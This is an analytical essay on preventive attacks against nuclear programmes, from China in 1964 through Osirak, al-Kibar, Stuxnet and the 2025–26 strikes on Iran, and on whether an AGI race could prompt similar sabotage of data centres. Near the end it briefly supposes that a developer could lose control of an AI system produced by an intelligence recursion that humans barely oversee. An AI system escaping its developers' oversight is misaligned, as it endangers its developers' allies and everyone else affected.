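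China exploded its bomb on 16 October. The day before, CIA scientists had written that a test could come at any time and would probably come within six to eight months. Debris from the explosion showed that the bomb contained uranium. Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory material in January, and workers had assembled a complete device by 19 August. By the time the advisers met in September, the window for their main purpose, preventing the test, had probably closed, though bombing the plants could have delayed later bombs. A raid on Baotou, the site Kennedy had asked about, would have been aimed at a plutonium reactor, but there was no such reactor at the site.

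Proposals to attack continued after the test. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, demanded a strike before China could deliver its weapons. In 1965 American naval officials, who feared that China would soon have missiles at sea, proposed sinking its first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. The test was supposed to end the opportunity to strike, but those who favoured an attack moved the deadline to the next stage of the programme. China behaved much as Robert Johnson had predicted, and Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

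### Israel and Iraq's reactor, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly described the purchase as the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon (Reiter, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, 2005). Before bombing the reactor, Israel spent five years trying to stop the project by diplomacy, mainly by pressing France and the United States (Israel Hayom, *Israel marks 40 years since famed raid that destroyed Iraq's would-be nuclear*, 2021). In April 1979 its agents also blew up the reactor's core in a French factory, three days before the core was due to leave for Iraq. Time's *Attack* put the resulting delay at two years.

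For a while the Iran–Iraq War seemed to make an Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor unnecessary. Iranian jets lightly damaged the site in September 1980, and France withdrew most of its technicians. The Israelis assumed that construction would stop indefinitely, but the French technicians returned.

Israel explained its timing the day after the raid, in a statement reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). Its sources had said the reactor would start operating at the beginning of either July or September 1981. Israel argued that bombing the reactor once it was "hot" would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad, which no Israeli government could consider, so it would have to watch while Iraq made its bombs.

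Some estimates in 1981 put Iraq five to ten years from a bomb, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Opera*, but Israel saw a shorter window because it expected a strike to become much more dangerous once the reactor started. American officials had reasoned in the same way about Baotou. In the autumn of 1963 they tried to send a spy plane with an infrared camera to find out whether the supposed reactor there was running, because they would have ruled out striking a working reactor. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins of Osirak in 1982, rejected the claim that an attack on the working reactor would have spread fallout over Baghdad. If he was right, the risk of fallout gave Israel no reason to strike before the reactor started.

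Israeli leaders disagreed about the raid until the end. Planners expected it to delay Iraq by several months or at most several years, and Yehoshua Sagi, the head of military intelligence, doubted that this justified the operational risk and the reaction abroad. According to Time, the government cancelled one attack in February 1981, after Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin objected, and another in March. It postponed a third in May when opposition leader Shimon Peres objected to the timing. By then word of the plan was beginning to leak, which gave Israel another reason not to wait.

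On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Iraqi reactor in less than two minutes. Israel had chosen a Sunday so that the foreign experts would be away, and it told the Security Council that none had been harmed. But the attack killed a French civilian and at least ten Iraqi soldiers, according to *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021).

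The reaction abroad proved bearable for Israel. The United States suspended deliveries of fighter jets but softened its position after about a week, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. In September 1982 it even withdrew from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites, for several months because the agency's members had rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials.

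### Whether the raid stopped Iraq's bomb

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991, and many people credit the raid for that. After the war, sanctions and inspections kept Iraq from building one. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official whom Reiter quotes, argues that the raid only delayed the programme, but by just enough that Iraq never got another chance.

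Reiter doubts that there was much to set back, because the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. The CIA estimated that it could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, so by these estimates Iraq would have needed anywhere from seven or eight months to five years to make enough for one bomb, assuming it escaped detection. To make that much, its engineers would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day and IAEA inspectors visiting regularly. The work would also have used more fuel than research did, and France could have stopped supplying it.

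According to an American cable from July 1980 that Daragahi describes, France also secretly irradiated the enriched uranium before shipping it, which made it useless for weapons. French officials could not publicize this because the Iraqis did not know about some of the safeguards. A government deciding whether to strike may therefore not know the most reassuring fact about its target, because someone else has good reason to hide it.

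After the raid on Osirak, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. In August 1981 the US State Department's intelligence branch called the damage to the programme temporary and warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb.

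*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) draws on newer Iraqi sources and finds that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Although the programme was very inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later. Reiter had thought it an overstatement to date the weapons programme from the raid, because Saddam had ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. The two accounts disagree about when Iraq began in earnest, but both find that it tried harder after the raid.

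The main reply comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best available. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to the slower route of uranium enrichment, where it failed because of supply and engineering problems. Otherwise, he suggests, Iraq might have spent the money on secret plutonium reactors. Reiter answers that Iraq made more progress with enrichment than Tamsett allows. By August 1990 it had a working centrifuge and plans for a thousand more, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraq began designing a secret reactor in 1985 but never got beyond theoretical studies. Reiter also thinks Iraq would have lacked a bomb in 1991 even without the raid, because it had not solved problems such as shaping the explosives that compress the core.

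Braut-Hegghammer's account is more persuasive because it can explain both the technical delay and the larger effort. Nobody can establish whether Iraq would have started a secret programme anyway once inspectors had frustrated its efforts at Osirak. Reiter accepts that it might have, though probably later. Pollack's argument also depends on Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait in 1990, which led to the war that ended the programme. Israel could not have counted on that in 1981. If Saddam had waited a few years, Iraq might have got the bomb, and the raid might now be remembered as the reason.

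### Israel and Syria's reactor, 2007

Israel's second target was a building at al-Kibar, near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. By the spring of 2007, Israeli intelligence had photographs from inside the building and had concluded that it was a nearly complete reactor of North Korean design. American agencies agreed, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's fuel and had little evidence of work on a warhead, so President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. Israel bombed it alone on 6 September.

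As at Osirak, Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started, this time because a later attack might have polluted the Euphrates with radioactive material. Israel most feared a war with Syria, so it said nothing in public so that President Bashar al-Assad would not feel obliged to respond. Assad did not retaliate. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared away the wreckage, and Israel acknowledged the attack only in 2018.

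Syria is not known to have built another reactor since Israel destroyed the one at Al-Kibar in 2007, which suggests that the preventive attack worked. In *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli institute INSS in 2018, Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid on Osirak and headed military intelligence during the one on Al-Kibar, argues that both raids delayed the programmes for much longer than the physical damage alone would have done. But he attributes the extra delay to what happened afterwards, which in Syria included a civil war from 2011. The four years between the raid and the war are too few to show that Assad had given up. Yadlin also warns that Israel's enemies have learned from both attacks and made their later projects harder to hit.

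### The wider record

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, counts only three targeted attacks on nuclear sites up to 2011: the two Israeli raids and the Allied attacks of 1942–43 on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German programme. Her count excludes strikes during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* uses a broader definition and finds more than a dozen cases since 1941.

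In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) used statistics to study when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. Their data cover every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which the target had no nuclear weapons. Because they include attacks that governments considered and rejected, they come closer than most studies to counting the missed opportunities, as Lebow's argument about windows requires.

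Fuhrmann and Kreps expected an attack to be more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the country seeking the bomb had a highly autocratic government, and when their foreign policies were opposed. The results supported these expectations. They also found that states attack when they believe the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter attackers, and governments that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept serious consequences.

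For violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and another team later reproduced both figures from the original data and code. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. In a logit model, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, this coefficient would multiply the odds of an attack by about 17, with an interval from 2.4 to more than 120. Such imprecision is hard to avoid because attacks have been so rare.

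In a second study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann asked whether the attacks had worked. They counted state-sanctioned uses of force, in peace and in war, that aimed to delay the development of nuclear weapons, and compared what happened to each programme afterwards. Attacks had caused delays in several cases, so the sceptics had generalised too far, but attacks were less reliable than their advocates claimed. Kreps and Fuhrmann also doubted that future attackers would have the conditions that had made earlier attacks succeed. With so few cases, they could not separate the effect of the attacks from that of wars, sanctions and policy changes that happened at the same time. Governments also tend to attack where they expect to succeed, so the record looks better than it would if targets were chosen at random.

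In her brief, Braut-Hegghammer hypothesises that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, or fail to find a willing supplier. One that has got further may either give up or pursue the bomb with more determination. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and now has a stronger motive, so an attack may speed up its programme. The hypothesis fits Syria better than Iraq, which had only an imported reactor in 1981 and still expanded its efforts after the strike.

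### What carries over to AI

States that considered striking a rival's nuclear programme could identify an event that would end their chance to strike, and could often see it coming. Workers had to load fuel into a reactor, and in August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower going up at China's test site. AI models improve more gradually, from one training run to the next, and even their developers may disagree about whether a given version counts as AGI. Switching on a data centre also doesn't make bombing it more dangerous to people nearby, whereas Israel expected bombing Osirak to become much more dangerous once the reactor was running.

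Without a deadline, a divided cabinet could keep postponing a strike, as Begin's did until just before the summer of 1981. But it might also invent a deadline, such as the start of a large training run or the opening of an underground data centre, and rush to strike before then. The fallout argument at Osirak suggests that such a deadline can be persuasive even if the date is wrong.

Nuclear programmes also offered few targets, and these had no duplicates elsewhere, whereas an AI developer can copy its model weights. Once China had assembled its first device, bombing its plants could affect only later weapons. An AI project would reach a comparable point when it stored its first safe copy of the weights abroad.

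The problem that misled American intelligence about China's bomb is worse for AI. American analysts understood both ways of making a bomb and had photographs of the Lanzhou plant, which enriched the uranium, but they expected China to use the other method and watched Baotou instead. Nobody yet knows for certain which methods will lead to superintelligence, so a government watching a rival's largest data centres could miss a smaller team with a better idea.

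How quickly the target recovers would depend on who built the destroyed equipment. Iraq could not replace Osirak because France would not rebuild it. A country that imports its advanced chips is similarly exposed. A leading developer with secure supplies is closer to the end of Braut-Hegghammer's scale where rebuilding is fast and an attack mainly strengthens the resolve to continue. The delay might then be short, but even a short delay could matter in a close AI race. Robert Johnson, by contrast, thought an attack that delayed China's bomb by four or five years would achieve little, because China would get the bomb eventually and the United States could live with that.

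Johnson's case for restraint also relied on the United States remaining far stronger than China after the test. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage cannot make that assumption, so the 1964 decision is weak evidence that it would hold back. The finding that retaliation does not deter attackers is just as hard to apply to AI projects, because the targets in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do.

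In August 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb nearly five years earlier, which makes this the nearest precedent for threatening a nuclear-armed target. The Soviet Union never carried out the threat, and according to Burr and Richelson, it remains unclear whether its leaders meant it.

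## Historical case: sabotage, burial and strikes in Iran

Israel destroyed the reactors in Iraq and Syria with one raid each, but Iran's nuclear programme has no single building whose loss would end it. Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges, which concentrates the isotope used in power stations and bombs. It has spread this work over several sites, some of them underground. Iran denies wanting a bomb, but for more than fifteen years the United States and Israel have tried to keep it from being able to build one, first with a computer worm, then with sanctions and threats, and since June 2025 with air strikes.

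### Stuxnet and the plant at Natanz

In May 2008, President George W. Bush reportedly refused Israel's request for approval to attack Iran's nuclear sites. A few weeks later, more than a hundred Israeli aircraft took part in an exercise in which the fighters flew 862 nautical miles. Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, was 860 nautical miles from their base, according to Sobelman's *Restraining an Ally* (2018).

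Bush did not want to support an Israeli strike, and diplomacy alone might not have reassured Israel. His military advisers offered him a third option, a cyber operation (Aanonsen, 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*). The United States and Israel developed malware, later known as Stuxnet, that changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz until some of them broke. The control room displayed old readings that looked normal, so the plant's managers blamed human error. Sobelman reports that fear of an Israeli air strike helped persuade Washington to go ahead, so the sabotage was partly a way to restrain Israel.

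*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates the damage using quarterly reports from the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, between 11% and 12% of the 8,692 installed at the peak. TheBlaze's *Stuxnet Cyberattack Was the Work of U.S. and Israel* (2012), which relays reporting by The New York Times, gives almost the same number, but as a fifth of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. The newspaper also dated the loss later, to a few weeks after outsiders discovered the worm in 2010. Up to 10% of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, so Iran lost about as many in a few months as it could normally lose in a year. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out faulty parts.

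Estimates of the delay range from two years to almost nothing. The New York Times (2012) reported that the Obama administration's internal estimate was 18 months to two years, while a later commentary from the Belfer Center put the delay at about a year. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) found the evidence of any impact inconclusive and argued that Iran may have gained from the attack, because the worm revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

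The production figures favour the lower estimates. Natanz produced low-enriched uranium faster while the centrifuges were breaking than in the months before. Iran's stock grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The plant might still have grown faster without the worm. In a second analysis, quoted in Dawn, Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium. David Sanger, the reporter who revealed the operation, pointed out in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that nobody will ever know what centrifuges Iran would have built otherwise. The highest estimate also came from the government that ran the operation, which had an interest in its success.

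### Fordow and the zone of immunity

In September 2009 President Barack Obama revealed that Iran had been secretly building a second enrichment plant, under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had started the plant before the centrifuges at Natanz broke, so it cannot have been a response to that damage.

Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, feared that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity". In a memoir excerpted in Tablet, he defines this as the point at which an Israeli attack would do too little damage, and cause too short a delay, to be worth its risks. By this definition, Israel's window would close while an attack could still do some damage. Barak was concerned about dispersal as well as burial, and warned in November 2011 that Iran was spreading its programme over many more sites, according to the Washington Institute.

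By Barak's account, an attack was losing value well before the zone of immunity began. In mid-2010 Israeli experts thought a strike would set Iran back by several years, and Barak hoped it might end the programme, since Iran would know that Israel could attack again. By late 2011 Israel had a better plan and a better-equipped force, but its analysts expected considerably less damage because Iran was hardening its programme faster than Israel was improving its ability to attack it.

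### Two allies with different clocks

The United States had more time than Israel because it had bombs that could penetrate fortified sites and aircraft to carry them. Defence Secretary Leon Panetta told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", whereas the United States could deliver "the knockout punch". Waiting weakened Israel's military option, while American weapons were improving. Barak had at first considered the American plan unusable because it would probably have led to a wider war, but by 2012 he believed that the United States could set the programme back by years within hours.

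The allies also disagreed about what they had to prevent. Israel wanted to stop Iran before it had a protected, dispersed programme that could produce a bomb quickly if its leaders chose to. Obama was prepared to wait until Iran tried to produce one. A state that can still strike late can wait for that proof, but a state with weaker weapons may have to strike before its rival has decided whether to build a bomb.

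Israel's alternative to an early strike was to trust the United States to act later. In 2012 Obama compared Iran to a school bully and the United States to Israel's stronger friend, who would not arrive until the afternoon. Barak replied that he did not doubt Obama's present intentions, but that Israel could not be sure the friend would come, because no leader can commit himself to what he will do in a year or two. The commitment problem can therefore arise between allies as well as rivals, and it can push the weaker ally towards an early attack.

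Israel's leaders used the possibility of such an attack to bargain with Washington. From late 2011 they made military preparations that American intelligence would notice, refused to promise much warning, and demanded harsher sanctions on Iran. American officials visited Israel about every two weeks, partly because they thought it would not attack while one of them was on the way. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought Israel's campaign brought the sanctions forward by perhaps a year.

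Sobelman leaves open whether Israel ever meant to attack. Tamir Pardo, then head of the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, also had doubts and said that only one or two people could know about a deception on that scale. Public warnings that a window is closing are therefore weak evidence of what a government believes, because it may be trying to extract concessions from an ally.

### Repeated warnings

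Israeli leaders set several deadlines. In February 2012, for example, Barak warned that Iran was about to enter the "zone of immunity", as Jewish Journal's *Israel* (2012) reported.

| Date | Warning or forecast | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2010 | Israeli leaders privately expect immunity to begin late in 2012 | The chief of staff says the attack plan is not ready | Tablet |
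| November 2011 | Barak expects immunity in "probably three quarters" of a year | The US Congress passes sanctions on Iran's oil sector and central bank | Sobelman |
| February 2012 | Barak says Iran is about to enter the zone, and Panetta sees a strong likelihood of an Israeli strike before June | June passes without a strike | Jewish Journal, Sobelman |
| August 2012 | Israeli columnists report that Netanyahu and Barak favour a strike before the US election in November | Barak privately tells Washington that he no longer favours one | Sobelman |
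| September 2012 | Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu puts the critical stage in spring or summer 2013 | The United States and Iran are negotiating by that summer | Sobelman |

Israel did not strike after any of these warnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015) reports that Barak later described three plans between 2010 and 2012 that fell through for different reasons. In 2010 the obstacle was the chief of staff, Gaby Ashkenazi, who Barak thought had misjudged the plan. Ashkenazi's successor approved the plan, but by then Barak could not count on enough support among senior ministers.

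The window for a strike did not close permanently either. Iran agreed in November 2013 to freeze parts of its programme, and the 2015 nuclear deal ended enrichment at Fordow (LobeLog's *The Attack on Iran that Wasn’t*). Israel's threats had helped bring about the negotiations, although Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake". The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later expanded enrichment again. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, just short of weapons grade, when Israel attacked in June 2025 (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)).

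### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, after coming close to attacking in April and May, according to Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran*. The day before, the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel's targets included enrichment plants, a centrifuge factory, the reactor at Arak and sites connected with weapons research. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, where Iran prepared uranium for enrichment and could turn it into metal.

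The American bombers carried 30,000-pound bombs that no other country owns. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, experts believed that no other bomb could destroy Iran's underground sites. Barak had been right that Israel would need help with the best-protected sites, though Israel could still do great damage elsewhere. American help came thirteen years after Barak's talk with Obama, under a different president.

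General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that all three sites had suffered "extremely severe damage and destruction". Yet a leaked US intelligence report estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while other US officials estimated about two years. The Institute for Science and International Security's later *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* called the damage extensive and in many cases catastrophic. Severe damage could still mean a short delay, because the time Iran needs to build a bomb also depends on whether it can recover its enriched uranium and process it elsewhere.

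Iran may have had such places. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies its nuclear sites, expected the underground halls at Natanz to be badly damaged because they were not very deep. But a much larger site inside a nearby mountain appeared intact, he told Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025). According to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran kept building at this site, which analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, after the strikes and did not answer the IAEA's questions about it.

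Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Scientific American's *U.S.’s and Israel’s war with Iran leaves uranium stockpiles uncertain* reports that they called Iran an imminent threat, chiefly because of its nuclear ambitions. An analyst told Israel National News that Iran had not been ready to rush for a bomb, but was setting up two underground sites, at Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan, which the earlier strikes had missed. If he was right, the nuclear motive for the war was preventive, even though the two governments called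 the threat imminent.

The new strikes added little to the damage at the enrichment plants, according to an analysis that The Jerusalem Post reported. They focused on sites that could help Iran turn enriched uranium into a weapon. On 3 March the Israeli army announced that it had struck Min Zadai, a partly underground complex where it said scientists were developing key components. If so, enough expertise had survived the first campaign for work to resume within nine months.

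Iran retaliated across the region, including against data centres in the Gulf. A ceasefire that began in April collapsed on 8 July, and the conflict remained unresolved in early December.

### What the bombing left behind

The enriched uranium probably survived both campaigns. In October 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran still held about 400 kilograms of it at the bombed sites, most of it under rubble (The Washington Times, 2025). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz.

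Nobody has been able to check these figures on site. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the facilities bombed in June 2025. The IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Grossi told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that Iran now makes the inspectors' return conditional on a wider agreement.

Enriched uranium resembles model weights in that it stores the results of work that machines have already done. Destroying Iran's centrifuges does not undo that work, though Iran would still need some centrifuges to enrich the uranium to weapons grade. But Iran cannot copy its uranium the way an AI developer can copy weights, so it would permanently lose the stock if an attacker seized or destroyed all of it.

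The United States and Israel had not clearly reached the point of futility by the end of 2026. Iran was not known to have built a bomb, and the strikes had probably increased the time it would need to build one. But the bombing had also deprived them of the inspectors' knowledge of what was left. An attacker that cannot tell how much survived may stop too early, or keep attacking a programme that is no longer a threat.

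### Whether hardening protected Iran

Hardening probably helped Iran avoid an Israeli attack for some years, but it was not the main reason Israel held back in 2010–12. Barak and Sobelman give more weight to opposition within Israel and pressure from Washington. In fact, Barak argued at the time for attacking soon, before Iran's nuclear sites became immune.

Hardening also drew in the United States, a stronger opponent than Israel. The Pentagon sped up work on the bomb it later dropped on Fordow, partly to reassure Israel. After June 2025, the unfinished underground sites added to American and Israeli fears that Iran would rebuild in secret. This fits the earlier timing example, in which the attacker strikes sooner because it expects the target to be hardened.

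However, Iran might not have been safer without hardening. Iraq's Osirak reactor stood above ground, and a single raid destroyed it. The effect of Fordow's depth is also hard to separate from that of its secrecy, which prompted the Obama administration to increase the pressure on Iran in 2009. A rival that hardens its sites openly and lets inspectors in might cause less alarm, but Iran never did this long enough to test the idea.

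### Iran as a model for MAIM

In September 2025, five months before the second war, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear development. The comparison supports their claim that states will sabotage a rival's project when they find it threatening enough. The attackers also moved up much of the escalation ladder that MAIM describes, from espionage and covert sabotage to air strikes and finally a wider war.

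MAIM is meant to deter, but sabotage did not deter Iran. Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew almost tenfold in the years around Stuxnet, and it accepted limits only after sanctions and negotiations. The contest was also one-sided because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of advanced AI, cites Stuxnet as evidence that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. It notes that the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges, though the share of machines lost is a poor measure of the time lost. Its stronger point is that AI developers might recover from covert sabotage much faster than Iran did, because they track training closely and can return to a saved version of the model.

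Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that if a rival hardens its project while rejecting transparency and negotiations, other states will have ample confirmation that it is belligerent. Iran's digging after June 2025 is harder to interpret. A government that wanted a bomb would have dug, but so would one that only expected more air strikes, and the latter might also have kept inspectors out to avoid revealing targets.

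This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspection. In Iran, the threat of an attack helped start the talks that led to the 2015 deal, which let inspectors monitor the programme closely. The attack itself weakened monitoring, and by November 2026 the IAEA could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was.

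## Expert analysis: would an AI breakthrough create pressure to strike

In a race for AGI between the United States and China, a strike by either country on the other's project would be an attack on a nuclear power, unlike a strike on Iran. Analysts disagree about whether a breakthrough would frighten a government into attacking, and about whether the government that is behind or the one that is ahead would have more reason to strike.

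### The beliefs behind a preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory of preventive war to AGI. The research organisation RAND later published their working paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They leave aside whether AGI is technically feasible and ask what would follow politically if rapid progress continued. In their framework, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes at some length, the pressure to attack depends on four variables:

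1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
2. how well the available methods of prevention would work;
3. what those methods would cost;
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

The kind of shift matters as much as its size. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to come quickly and the first state to keep its lead. If armies and companies instead take years to put AGI to use, a trailing government has time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack. Clark concludes that the risk largely depends on whether national leaders come to believe in AGI at all.

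The fourth variable helps explain why the same breakthrough would alarm some governments and not others. If an American company built AGI, Chinese leaders might expect Washington to threaten their country's survival. British leaders do not expect such a threat, even though Britain would also fall further behind the United States.

Leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent the shift without starting a general war, which could harm them as much as the rival's AGI. That is hard to believe when both sides are nuclear powers. A government would need to hold all these beliefs at once, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash consider the probability of war low in absolute terms.

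### Why a monopoly might be more dangerous than a race for one

Burdette and Demelash also worked through three scenarios for preventive military action. They found that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In the likelier case, a state that already has AGI attacks a rival that is about to get it. This is surprising because the usual account, including the one given for MAIM, is that a trailing government strikes the leader before it is too late.

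In the theory of preventive war, a state with a monopoly on AGI counts as the declining state even though it is ahead, because its relative power is at its peak and will fall once its rival catches up. Three of the four variables seem to favour an attack by the monopolist. It knows that AGI is possible and has seen what it can do, whereas a trailing government has to guess. Its rival still needs chips and data centres to finish the work, so a strike could stop or delay that work. The monopolist may also be able to use its own AI to plan the attack, break into the rival's networks and defend itself afterwards, which would make the attack easier and retaliation less damaging.

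Fear of later conflict gives the laggard a stronger motive to strike than the leader. A state that has AGI can probably tolerate a rival that has it too, while a state without it may expect to be at its rival's mercy. But the leader has the better opportunity to strike, and Burdette and Demelash's finding implies that opportunity would matter more than motive.

The nuclear record partly supports this. Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, attacked reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States bombed Iran. Both attackers were keeping rivals out of a group they already belonged to. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. So even if a monopoly makes an attack more likely, an attack can still be unlikely.

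If the finding is right, the trailing state would lose its chance to prevent the monopoly at about the time of the leader's breakthrough, and the leader would gain a chance to preserve it. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. Burdette and Demelash's result suggests also considering the period just after one state succeeds, when its rival may be only months behind.

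Burdette and Demelash recommend reducing the danger by making attacks more expensive and less effective. If AGI requires enormous data centres, a country should spread them out, harden them and build spares, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. MAIM's supporters, by contrast, want the sites left exposed. The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different periods. A dispersed and hardened network would be a poor target once built, but a rival that expected to lose its chance might strike during construction, as in the timing example above.

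### The case that a rival would have to act

Hendrycks and Khoja expect much more pressure to attack than Burdette and Demelash do. Their argument does not depend on any particular weapon, because a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could keep inventing and fielding new ones faster than its rivals could respond, and might eventually be able to undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust it to refrain, so they would treat its sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

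Critics have replied that no country is likely to get that far ahead. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, for example, pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could be enough if the leader starts an intelligence recursion, because its research would then speed up while its rival's did not. Their case therefore depends heavily on the recursion, since without it the lead would not grow and the trailing state would do better to copy than to attack.

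They also give a reason for alarm even if the developer has no hostile intentions. Humans would have little oversight of an intelligence recursion, and the developer might lose control of the resulting system, which would endanger even its allies. A promise not to abuse superintelligence would not reassure a government that feared an accident, so states other than the developer's enemies could also have a motive for sabotage.

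Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the words better describe the pursuit of total dominance, and that a state could regard a rival's pursuit of it as an act of war. They concede that few people see it this way today, but expect opinion to change as governments understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Meanwhile, they argue, intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres.

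It seems right that such units would prepare, but that is little evidence that leaders would give the order. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs had a plan to bomb China's nuclear plants, but a year later President Johnson decided against an unprovoked attack. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. This claim is too strong, because in the models of preventive war described earlier, a rational state often waits when war would be too damaging or the loss of power too small. Hendrycks and Khoja do not show that the loss of power in an AI race would always outweigh the damage of a war.

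Their point about Russia is more convincing. A country with a weak AI programme cannot hope to catch up, so if it also lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models, it might prefer preventive war. China has the better option of continuing to compete.

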